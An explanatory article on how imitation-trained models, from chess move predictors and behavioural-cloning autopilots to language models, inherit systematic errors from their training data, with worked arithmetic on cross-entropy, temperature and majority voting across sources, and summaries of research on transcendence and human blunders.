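# How Machine-Learning Models Inherit Systematic Errors from Their Training Data

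## Learning from examples, and what counts as an inherited flaw

Many machine-learning models learn by imitation. Engineers collect examples of what people or other programs did or wrote, and adjust a model until it predicts those examples well. Specialists call this imitation training, or behavioural cloning when the examples are actions. It can teach a model a skill without anyone writing down the rules, but it can also teach the model mistakes. A source is whoever or whatever produced the examples: a player, an author, a programmer, a human rater or another model. An inherited flaw is an error that a model makes because its training data contains it.

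A club chess player might have a bad habit in his favourite opening. When a certain pawn is left undefended, he usually takes it with his queen. The capture loses because the queen is trapped a few moves later. Someone then trains a program on his games to predict his next move from the position on the board. When that position comes up, the program takes the pawn too. It has learnt that he usually makes this capture, though nothing in its training labelled the move as good.

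This player is invented, but *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in real players. The researchers started with Maia, a neural network that predicts the moves of human players at a given strength, and trained 400 copies further, each on one person's games. They then checked which copy best predicted a player's blunders in a set of 100 games, counting as a blunder any move that cut the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. The player's own copy did best 98.9% of the time, so blunders are evidently personal enough for a model to learn. With all moves included the figure was 98.3%, a difference of two or three players in 400, so it would be rash to conclude that mistakes are more personal than good moves.

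### Training as prediction

The training data for the chess program is a long list of positions, each with the move the player made. For a language model it is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Either way the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. The training procedure looks up what the source actually did and charges a penalty, the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that move or token. A continuation that the model rated at 90% costs 0.11, and one that it rated at 1% costs 4.6. For a text of tokens y₁ to y_T that follows a prompt x, the penalties add up to

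L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

where π is the model's probability for the token that came next. Training shifts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in whichever direction lowers the average penalty, and repeats this a great many times.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, they learn from chosen examples, ratings or checked results. Training on chosen examples uses the same loss as pretraining, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, so whatever is true of the loss in pretraining is also true there. Training on ratings or checked results uses a different objective.

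A two-move example shows what this loss favours. Suppose the position with the loose pawn came up 100 times in the player's games. He captured 80 times and retreated the queen 20 times, and the retreat is the sound move. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the capture. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is zero where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8.

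| Model's probability of capturing | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.69 |
| 20% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.93 |

The model that retreats 99 times in 100 plays the best chess of any in the table, but it has by far the highest loss. The model that blunders exactly as often as the man did has the lowest. The formula doesn't include what happens to the queen, so the losses would be the same if the capture were brilliant and the retreat a blunder.

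The result holds for any number of options. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. According to *Know When You're Wrong*, the model's probabilities therefore come to reflect the frequencies in the data. Real models never reach the minimum, but in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue briefly that they should come close in at least one respect. If a model's probabilities for its more likely outputs were too low overall, scaling them all up together would lower the loss, and ordinary training should find such a simple adjustment.

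Something similar seems to hold for the meaning of whole answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew many answers to the same question from models of various sizes and grouped the answers by meaning. When models had only been pretrained and answered directly, the share of answers that agreed was close to the chance that the majority answer was right, so where 70% agreed, that answer was right about 70% of the time. This match broke down after post-training by reinforcement learning, and also when models reasoned at length before answering.

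I think this is because most of what people write on ordinary quiz questions is correct, not because pretraining optimizes for truth.

*Know When You're Wrong* states that the model's probabilities are trustworthy provided that the training data represents the real task. Where most of the training text is wrong, the same mechanism should produce a confident wrong answer.

Exact chess positions seldom recur. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that by the fifteenth move of each side, only 0.02% of positions had also appeared in the training games. A model therefore has to match frequencies across similar positions, so it usually learns a player's habits and only rarely memorizes a move.

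How often the habit shows also depends on the temperature, T, a setting that makes a model's choices more varied when high and favors the most probable answer when low. The usual rule raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A program trained on the 80–20 player captures 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5, and every time near zero. If a player blunders only 20 times in 100, the same settings reduce the program's blunder rate from 20% to 6% and then to zero.

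*Otter* (2026) describes a model that predicts human chess moves and reports that the model underpredicts blunders. The paper attributes this to blunders being rare and carrying little weight in the loss. The two-move arithmetic suggests a further cause. The loss would train the model to give a 20% probability to a blunder that people play 20% of the time, but the blunder disappears from the predictions when only the most probable move is picked.

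### Three conditions

For an error to count as an inherited flaw, three things have to be true of it:

1. The output is wrong by an external standard, that is, a way to judge an answer that does not depend on the training data, such as a chess engine, a proof or a test suite.
2. The pattern is in the training data.
3. Without that pattern in its data, the model would err less often.

The queen capture is clearly an inherited flaw, though other cases are harder to judge. A chess engine rejects the move, 80 of the training games contain it, and a program trained on the same games without those captures would have only the retreat to imitate.

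A chess player may knowingly give up a knight for an attack that a good defender would beat off, because he finds such games more fun. Whether a program that copies him is making an error depends on the standard used to judge the move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) labels as a blunder any move that lowers the player's chance of winning by ten percentage points or more. From a level position, that is a loss of about 1.7 pawns by McIlroy-Young and colleagues' conversion. A knight is worth roughly three pawns, so giving one up for an attack worth one pawn is a blunder by that rule, whatever the player intended. Judged by his actual results against club opponents who defend badly, the same sacrifice might be a good move. Both standards are external, but they can classify the same move differently, so it is best to name the standard before looking at what the model does.

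Whether a model's error counts as an inherited flaw does not depend on what the source believed or intended. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for statements by AI systems. It calls a statement truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the speaker's belief, and it proposes checking for truthfulness. Its example is GPT-3, a language model of that period, which would repeat the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck (the kind of answer that the TruthfulQA test questions probe for). The claim is false even though many of the people who wrote it were sincere.

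The second condition is harder to apply to a dialect form that teachers mark as an error. In African American English, "she be working" is a regular construction that means she usually works. If a company trains a grammar checker on essays that teachers have corrected, the checker may flag the phrase. The flag is wrong by the grammar of the dialect, and the pattern behind it comes from the teachers' marks. If the company trains a text generator on the same essays without the marks, the generator may write "she be working" in a letter that has to be in standard English. The phrase is wrong by the standard of that letter, and the pattern comes from the pupils' sentences. The same essays can therefore pass on two opposite flaws, so saying that a flaw "is in the data" means little without specifying which part of the data and which source.

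The third condition helps classify errors about facts that were true when someone wrote them down. Texts from before 2020 describe the United Kingdom as a member of the European Union. If a model still gives this answer because the older sentences outnumber the newer ones, removing the older ones should help, so the error is an inherited flaw even though the sources were correct when written. By contrast, suppose a company changed its chief executive after the engineers had finished collecting text, and the model names the old one. Deleting every sentence about him would not supply the new name, and the model would probably guess another wrong one. This error comes from a missing fact, so it does not meet the condition.

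This last condition is a claim about cause. The direct way to check it is to retrain the model without the suspect data, but retraining is often too expensive.

### Mistake or preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot tell from the record of a player's games alone, however long, which moves are slips and which are choices. If they are right, we need a standard from outside the record to tell them apart.

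1. What a person does depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. The wants are a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. Everything else is a planner p, which includes the person's skill, ignorance and biases. Behaviour is the planner applied to the reward: π = p(R).

2. An observer sees only π. The argument generously grants perfect knowledge of it, including what the person would do in situations that never came up, so further observation cannot help.

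3. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and output π. The chess player may want to win and have a blind spot about his queen. He may equally want to lose his queen and be very good at it.

4. Preferring the simplest explanation does not break the tie. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must generate π, so it cannot be much shorter than π itself, and some absurd pairs are about that short. One is a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a perfect but short-sighted maximiser, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives a pair of about the same length, so simplicity cannot tell a person's wants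 from their exact opposite.

5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes takes what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. It is trivially true that some planner always fits. The results on simplicity hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short to write, but which languages count as reasonable is an old open question. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture. The support for it is qualitative, namely that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and even contradict themselves when the order of questions changes. The conclusion needed here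 does not depend on the conjecture, since the reversed pair alone is enough to leave the observer unable to tell which explanation is right.

Part of the difficulty remains even if people choose sensibly. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that one can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the opposite danger, in which an observer resolves the ambiguity by assuming a wrong model of how people choose and can then draw faulty conclusions about what they want.

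A program that learns by imitation doesn't try to separate the players' errors from their tastes and habits. It copies their policy, π, in which all three look alike. An auditor who has only the game records can't tell them apart either.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept, however, that people resolve this ambiguity every day. People constantly judge one another's aims and lapses and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The remaining questions are which assumptions are enough and how well they work in practice.

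Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried assuming either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's reward on some of the tasks. In both cases, they also assumed that people plan in the same way on similar tasks. They tested the idea on simulated agents with built-in biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, that crossed a grid towards rewards. Learning the bias from data could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, the neural network that stood in for the agent's planning was inexact, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the bias. The assumptions therefore get around the impossibility proof but do not make the inference accurate.

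Knowing the aim helps a great deal. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. Given that aim and some limits on the form beliefs can take, researchers can infer what the players believe about their chances from the direction of their serves. Chess has a similarly clear aim, with outcomes scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the club player wants to win, taking the pawn is a mistake.

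Another outside check is to look at how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he is ahead. Her call fits either aim, but someone who could read the procedure in her head would know which she had. They add that this works only if one can tell what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard in a program and harder in a brain.

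These replies seem sufficient for the queen capture and for code that has to pass a test. They are much weaker for the knight sacrifice, where the player's aim is what is in doubt.

### Errors with other causes

A model can also make errors that don't come from mistakes in its data. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model that fits error-free text well should still produce certain errors. Of the causes they list, only errors copied from the data are inherited flaws. The others include facts too rare to learn, models unable to represent the task, inputs unlike the training data, and problems too hard for any computer.

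Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example of facts too rare to learn. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it has to have seen the date in training, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The training text didn't need to contain any of those dates next to his name, because the model had learned what a birthday looks like and filled one in.

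Models that cannot represent the task fail more regularly. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities whether the sentence is about a woman or a man. On an even mix of such sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time, even if its training data has no errors.

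DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelt the word out and got 1. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that V3's error came from the weaker model itself rather than from the data.

The letter-counting case shows that an error can recur without being inherited. A better model trained on the same data should count the letters correctly, but it would keep an inherited flaw. A better imitator of the club player, for example, will take the pawn about as often as he did.

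A model that has learnt only true things can still make mistakes on inputs unlike its training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. A model that has seen many correct sentences about lead being heavy, but few questions like this one, may wrongly answer "lead".

Too little data can have a similar effect in chess. For players with only 1,000 games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues' personal models predicted 49.7% of moves, while the general Maia model nearest to the player's strength predicted 52.7%. The researchers suspect that the personal models had fitted accidents in a small sample. A blunder by such a model may well be the model's own error rather than one learned from the player.

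The remaining errors are those a model copies from its training data. Kalai and colleagues describe these as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They don't treat the copying formally because they regard it as self-evident. It is self-evident for a model trained on one player who takes the pawn 80 times in 100, but much less obvious for a model trained on thousands of players who make mistakes in different places.

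## Why averaging removes scattered errors and keeps shared ones

A model trained only to predict the moves of many chess players can end up playing better than any of them. Researchers call it transcendence when a model scores higher than every source it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved when this can happen in a simplified setting, then tested the idea by training chess models on the games of weak players.

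Averaging helps explain which mistakes a model inherits. Scattered errors differ from source to source or from case to case, so no single wrong answer becomes very common, and the right answer can still be the most common one even if most sources miss it. A systematic error recurs in the same form. If enough sources share it, the wrong answer becomes the most common one, and a model that always gives its most probable answer will be wrong more often than the people it learned from.

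### From an average to a vote

Suppose that k sources answer the same kinds of question. For a question x, source i gives the answer y with probability f_i(y|x). Each question in the training data goes to one source, picked at random with equal chances. A model that minimises the cross-entropy loss matches the frequencies in its data, and here those frequencies are the average of the sources:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

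Sampling from this average cannot beat the best source. Zhang and colleagues give every answer a score, called its reward. A source's expected score on a question is the average reward of its possible answers, weighted by how likely the source is to give each one. If the model's probabilities are the average of the sources' probabilities, its expected score is the average of their expected scores. For example, if four sources score 40, 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 55. Proposition 1 follows because an average is never higher than the highest value in it.

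That result holds at a temperature of 1. Near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a majority vote among the sources. The comparison is a little loose, because each source contributes its whole spread of probabilities and the most probable answer may have far less than half the total weight.

Proposition 2 connects the vote to transcendence. The model outscores every source at all temperatures below some threshold if and only if it does so when it always gives its most probable answer. (Zhang and colleagues apply their temperature formula to the probabilities, while the usual formula works on their logarithms. The two differ at middling temperatures but agree near zero.) Proposition 2 doesn't establish whether the vote is right, but Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases in which it is.

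Proposition 3 needs only one source, which knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, one of them best, and a player moves at random nine times in ten. He plays the best move 13% of the time, 10% on purpose and 3% by luck, and each of the other moves 3% of the time. A model trained on enough of his games and sampled at a temperature near zero plays the best move every time.

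Proposition 4 covers the case of several sources, each always right on its own part of the questions and random on the rest. Suppose there are four such players and a position with 30 legal moves. If one player understands the position, averaging the four players' move probabilities gives the best move 27.5% and every other move 2.5%. The model can then play all four parts well, though each player is good at only one. The test has to include at least two of the parts, since a specialist would already be perfect on a test of only its own part.

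In both propositions, the sources choose their wrong answers completely at random, but people seldom do. A beginner who overlooks the best move is much more likely to take an undefended pawn than to play any other of the 29 wrong moves.

### Four players and one position

The effect of averaging depends on whether errors coincide. For example, imagine that four players face the same position, and each finds the best move, A, with probability 0.4 and makes a mistake with probability 0.6.

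In one version, each of the four players has a different favourite mistake. The average then gives the correct move, A, a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.15, so the most probable move is always right. In the other version, all four players favour the same mistake, B. The average then gives A 0.4 and B 0.6, so the most probable move is always wrong.

At a temperature of 0.5, the usual rule squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A's share is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 4 × 0.0225), or 64%, if the mistakes are different, and 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%, if they are the same.

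| Temperature | Best move played, different mistakes | Best move played, same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both versions, and the two models are equally good at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature makes one model better than any player and the other worse than any player.

When only some players share a mistake, the result depends on how many do. If three of the four players share mistake B, it has a weight of 0.45 and beats A's 0.4, but if only two share it, B has a weight of 0.3 and A wins. With many players, if a share s of them favour B and the rest make scattered mistakes, B has a weight of 0.6s, which exceeds 0.4 once s is more than two thirds.

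More generally, if each source is right with probability a, the shared mistake wins when

s > a / (1 − a)

If sources are right 20% of the time, a shared mistake becomes more common than the right answer once it makes up more than a quarter of their errors. If they are right more than half the time, no mistake can become more common than the right answer, even if every error is the same.

The a in this formula is a source's accuracy on one question, which can be far below its overall accuracy. For example, a test might have 100 positions. In 95 of them, every player finds the best move 60% of the time and the mistakes are scattered. The other five are traps, where every player makes the same mistake 70% of the time. Each player scores 58.5%. A model that always picks its most probable move scores 95% but falls into all five traps, which each player avoids 30% of the time. A model can therefore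 beat all its sources on the whole test and still make their shared mistakes more often than they do.

One source that keeps repeating an error, as the club player did with the loose pawn, can have the same effect as many sources that share it. Habits common to all players of one rating cause the same problem. So does a coherent false rule, which is a wrong procedure that sources apply in the same way to every problem of a type.

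### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs assume that every source contributes equally, which isn't true of real collections of games or text. Suppose each of the four players makes a different mistake, and one player supplied 70% of the games while the others supplied 10% each. His mistake has a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is more than A's 0.4, so the model will copy it even though no other player ever makes it. Predicting whether an error will survive therefore requires counting the examples that contain it as well as the people who make it.

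Unequal weights can also help if the sources who know most about a question supply most of its answers. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence might then be possible even without a low temperature, but they leave the analysis to later work.

They also assume that all sources face the same mix of questions, that every test question could have come up in training, that the data is unlimited and that the model can fit any pattern. Some of these assumptions fail in chess, where exact positions seldom recur after the opening. From then on, the vote can only work if the model pools the moves that different players made in similar positions.

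Zhang and colleagues mapped the model's internal representations of games in progress and found that positions with similar prospects of winning tended to lie near each other. This makes it plausible that the model pools moves from similar positions, but it doesn't show whether the model groups positions by the features that decide which move is best. If the model groups a trap with harmless positions that look similar, the players' sensible moves in the harmless positions could outweigh the right move in the trap.

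Chess also differs from the setting of the proofs, which assume answers are scored on a fixed set of questions, because each move in a game changes the positions that come next. A chess rating is a reasonable test of the general idea, but it doesn't test the theorems directly.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games that people played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and learned to predict the next character in games written as plain text. The text did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

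Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers had already estimated Lichess ratings for these Stockfish levels by playing them against Maia programs, so they could place their models on roughly the same scale as the human players.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give about 1450 for the weaker of the two. Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the argument predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

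To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000-cap model had played at a temperature of 0.001. They compared each of its moves with 100 moves sampled from the same model at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance from 37.8% to just under 40% on average. In some positions the gain was more than five percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mostly from a small number of positions. This fits the idea that weak players play sensibly for a while and then lose the game with one bad move. If different players make different bad moves, the model can avoid most of them.

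The model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 29.6% at 0.001. Some of the remaining 70% at the lower temperature must be moves nearly as good as Stockfish's. Others may be mistakes that many players share, or the model's own mistakes, since it isn't shown the board. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it is much better evidence that scattered errors disappear than that shared ones remain.

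To explain why the third model failed to pass its cap, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random slips. On this view, players rated 1500 are held back mostly by weaknesses they share, which a vote among them cannot correct.

They looked for support in the variety of moves. For a given position, they calculated the entropy of the players' choices and divided it by the largest value possible:

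H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂(number of legal moves)

H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. In the four-player example with 30 legal moves, H is about 0.44 when the mistakes differ and 0.20 when they coincide. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each collection and averaged H over the roughly 3,000 positions per collection that had more than 100 recorded moves. Average H was highest in the collection capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, as it should be if their explanation is right.

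This is weaker support than it looks. Positions that occur over 100 times are mostly openings, early middlegames and simple endings, so the measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where many games are decided. It also treats different good moves the same way as different mistakes. If players split evenly among four equally sound openings, H is 0.41, nearly the same as in the example where the players are wrong 60% of the time.

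There are also only three models, and the two that improved stopped at about the same level. A ceiling near 1500, caused by the model's small size or by playing blind, would produce the same pattern even if the datasets were equally varied. The entropy explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by training a larger model on the 1500 dataset, or by training the same model on games by players with similar ratings but less varied habits.

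Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which five labellers sorted random points into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the true rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The researchers then gave several pretrained language models a reading-comprehension test and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This second result shows that concentrating on the most probable answer helps outside chess, but it does not show transcendence because there is no score for the people who wrote the training text.

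Zhang and colleagues also point out a limit to this effect. Removing errors from the sources' answers is not evidence that a model can find a solution that none of the sources could have found.

### Sources that know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its sources. Denoising is the vote among sources, selection is relying on whichever source knows the subject, and generalisation is combining facts that no single source has put together.

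They tested all three in an invented world, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an open database, and replaced the names with fictional ones. The resulting world had about 25,000 people, places and things and 54,500 facts about them. Simulated sources wrote short paragraphs of simple sentences stating who governed a place or where someone had died. When a source had a fact wrong, it named another person or place of the same type. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

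In the denoising setting, every source knew the same fraction of the facts and made its errors independently. With 100 sources that each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the sources' accuracy, as Proposition 1 implies.

The result follows from the set-up. On a typical fact, about 20 of 100 sources give the right answer, and the other 80 give many different wrong names. If more than 20 of those 80 had given the same wrong name, the model would have learned that name. The experiment shows that a real language model can learn the most common answer from conflicting sources, but it leaves open how often human errors are this scattered. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote isn't reliable.

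Selection can keep a model from learning a shared error if people who know a subject write more about it than people who don't. Suppose nine out of ten people believe the same myth about a legal question, and the tenth is a lawyer who knows the right answer. If all ten write equally often, only 10% of the text is correct. If the lawyer writes ten times as much about the question as each of the others, 10/19 of the text, or just over half, is correct, and the most probable answer is the right one.

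Selection can even work at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right on their own subject and always wrong on the other's. The lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer 20%, and these shares are reversed for cryptography. On a test with equal numbers of questions on the two subjects, each of them scores 50%, but a model that samples from their combined text scores 80%.

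Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for two sources, a and b. Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their expected scores on question x, and let g(a|x) and g(b|x) be the shares of the training text on x that each of them wrote. If a model that matches the training text is to beat both, then on average over the test questions

(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) > 0

The condition means that each source must tend to write more on the topics where it is the better of the two. In the example, the product is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 on law and (−1) × (−0.6) = 0.6 on cryptography, so the average is 0.6 and the condition holds.

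The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one source is right about everything, the other is wrong about everything, and the accurate source supplies 80% of the text, the average is again 0.6. The model then scores 80%, below the accurate source's 100%. The model can outperform both sources only if each contributes correct information that the other lacks.

In their selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each source expertise in some of them. They varied how strictly the sources kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, the chance that a source wrote down a fact equaled its accuracy in that fact's cluster. At the loosest setting they tried, a source wrote down a fifth of the facts even in clusters where it was always wrong. With enough sources, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each source knew only 1% of the facts.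 It did better the more strictly the sources kept to what they knew.

Abreu and colleagues conclude that varied expertise can overcome misconceptions that non-experts share. The formula supports this, but the experiment is less direct evidence because it seems to give each source its own random errors, much as the denoising test did. A stricter test would give all the non-experts the same false belief and measure how much more the experts had to write before the model switched to the truth.

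For the third route, generalisation, Abreu and colleagues used questions that need two facts from different sources, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. They trained a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on data that included 80,000 examples in which a single source had both facts. On new questions that combined facts from different sources, the model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a simple shortcut such as naming the most common award. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model name the screenwriter before the award raised it to over 60%.

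This last experiment gave the sources no false beliefs, so it can't show whether combining facts would expose an error. It does show that a model can go beyond its sources without a vote, though with much more difficulty. By naming the screenwriter first, the model splits one hard question into two that some source has already answered. Abreu and colleagues therefore regard this as a return to selection.

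### The clean-up effect

In 1990, Donald Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie recorded people balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart and had a program learn rules from the recordings. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls this the first demonstration of behavioural cloning. The resulting controllers could be steadier than the people they copied, which researchers called the clean-up effect.

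Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie found the effect again in 1992 with a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, making a few turns and landing. The simulator recorded up to 1,000 control movements per flight, and the aircraft's state shortly before each one to allow for the pilot's reaction time. A program called C4.5 used these records to build decision trees (nested if-then rules) for the elevator, the rollers, the thrust and the flaps.

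Bain and Sammut (2001) explain the clean-up in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*. Every pilot's record contained needless movements, some from inconsistency and some to correct for a lapse of attention. C4.5 prunes its trees by cutting branches that rest on too few examples or don't improve predictions. The researchers pruned more and more heavily until the autopilot could no longer fly the plane, then kept the simplest version that still worked, which flew very smoothly.

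A pruned branch of such a tree generally predicts the most common action among the examples that reach it, so the autopilot does what the pilot did most often in similar situations. This is close to the case in Proposition 3, where a single source knows what to do but sometimes makes mistakes. If the pilot had banked too steeply in every turn, the autopilot would have done so too.

The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because people fly the same route in different ways. One pilot holds a steady altitude mainly with the throttle, while another keeps adjusting the elevators. Pooling their records could produce a bad autopilot even if neither pilot makes mistakes, because the program learned each control separately. A vote might combine one pilot's throttle setting with the other's elevator movement, which could work worse than either pilot's method. Averaging is safest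 when the right answer doesn't depend on what the source does next.

Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, reviewed work on balancing poles, flying aircraft, operating cranes and machining metal with electrical discharges. Researchers had seen clones surpass their originals in all of these tasks, but only occasionally. Bratko also describes a student who used a learning program to clone his own pole-balancing. The clone learned enough from his record to balance the pole well, but it did not reproduce his method, and it reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he did.

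More recently, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) found something similar with neural networks. In *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, they recorded 25 amateurs flying three aerobatic manoeuvres in a simulator and scored every attempt. The trained controllers sometimes outperformed the people they had learned from. Leaving out the worst 10% or 25% of attempts generally helped, although keeping only the best 60% could leave too few examples.

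The Split-S manoeuvre is a half roll that turns the aircraft upside down, followed by a half loop downwards. The volunteers often started the loop before they had finished the roll. A vote should preserve a shared error like this. Consistent with this, leaving out the worst attempts improved the controllers less for the Split-S than for the Immelmann, a half loop upwards followed by a half roll. This is only weak evidence, because each version of a controller had just five test flights.

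The early clones also lacked robustness. Bratko notes that the method did not guarantee a working clone from a given set of recordings, and that a clone that worked often failed when the task changed. Bain and Sammut add that a clone can fail completely in a situation outside its training data, because it has rules for what to do but no representation of its goal.

Researchers tried to fix this by changing what the program learned. Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, had it learn the path the operator steered separately from how the machine responds to its controls. Camacho and Brazdil, in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, built controllers around continual correction. Both papers report better results than with direct copying.

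The majority-vote argument suggests why clean copies can be so brittle. If a situation never came up in the training data, there are no examples from which to take a majority. A pilot who drifts off course and recovers has made a mistake, but a model can learn from the recording how to recover. Bain and Sammut note that adding noise during training can make a clone somewhat more robust, probably because it puts the aircraft into more of these situations. An engineer who deletes every flawed flight from the data also deletes some examples of recovery.

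## Chess models that reproduce a player's habitual mistakes

Chess is useful for testing whether models that imitate people also learn their mistakes, because players' moves are recorded and a chess engine can grade them. By 2020, people were playing over a million games a day on Lichess. The game records include every move, both players' ratings and often the time left on each clock.

An engine's grade is only an estimate, but positions with few pieces can be graded exactly. Programmers have worked backwards from final positions to build tablebases, which list the result of every such position under perfect play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase covering up to six pieces to find out when people make mistakes.

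### When people go wrong

Anderson and colleagues used about 200 million amateur games from an online server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded lost positions because a player can't blunder in one by this definition. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

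They measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential, β, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 18 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, β is 0.9. They then fitted a simple formula. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The formula gives blunder rates of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players when half the legal moves are blunders, and 38% and 8% when nine in ten are.

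The position often affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Among the amateurs, a 0.2 increase in β raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a β of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

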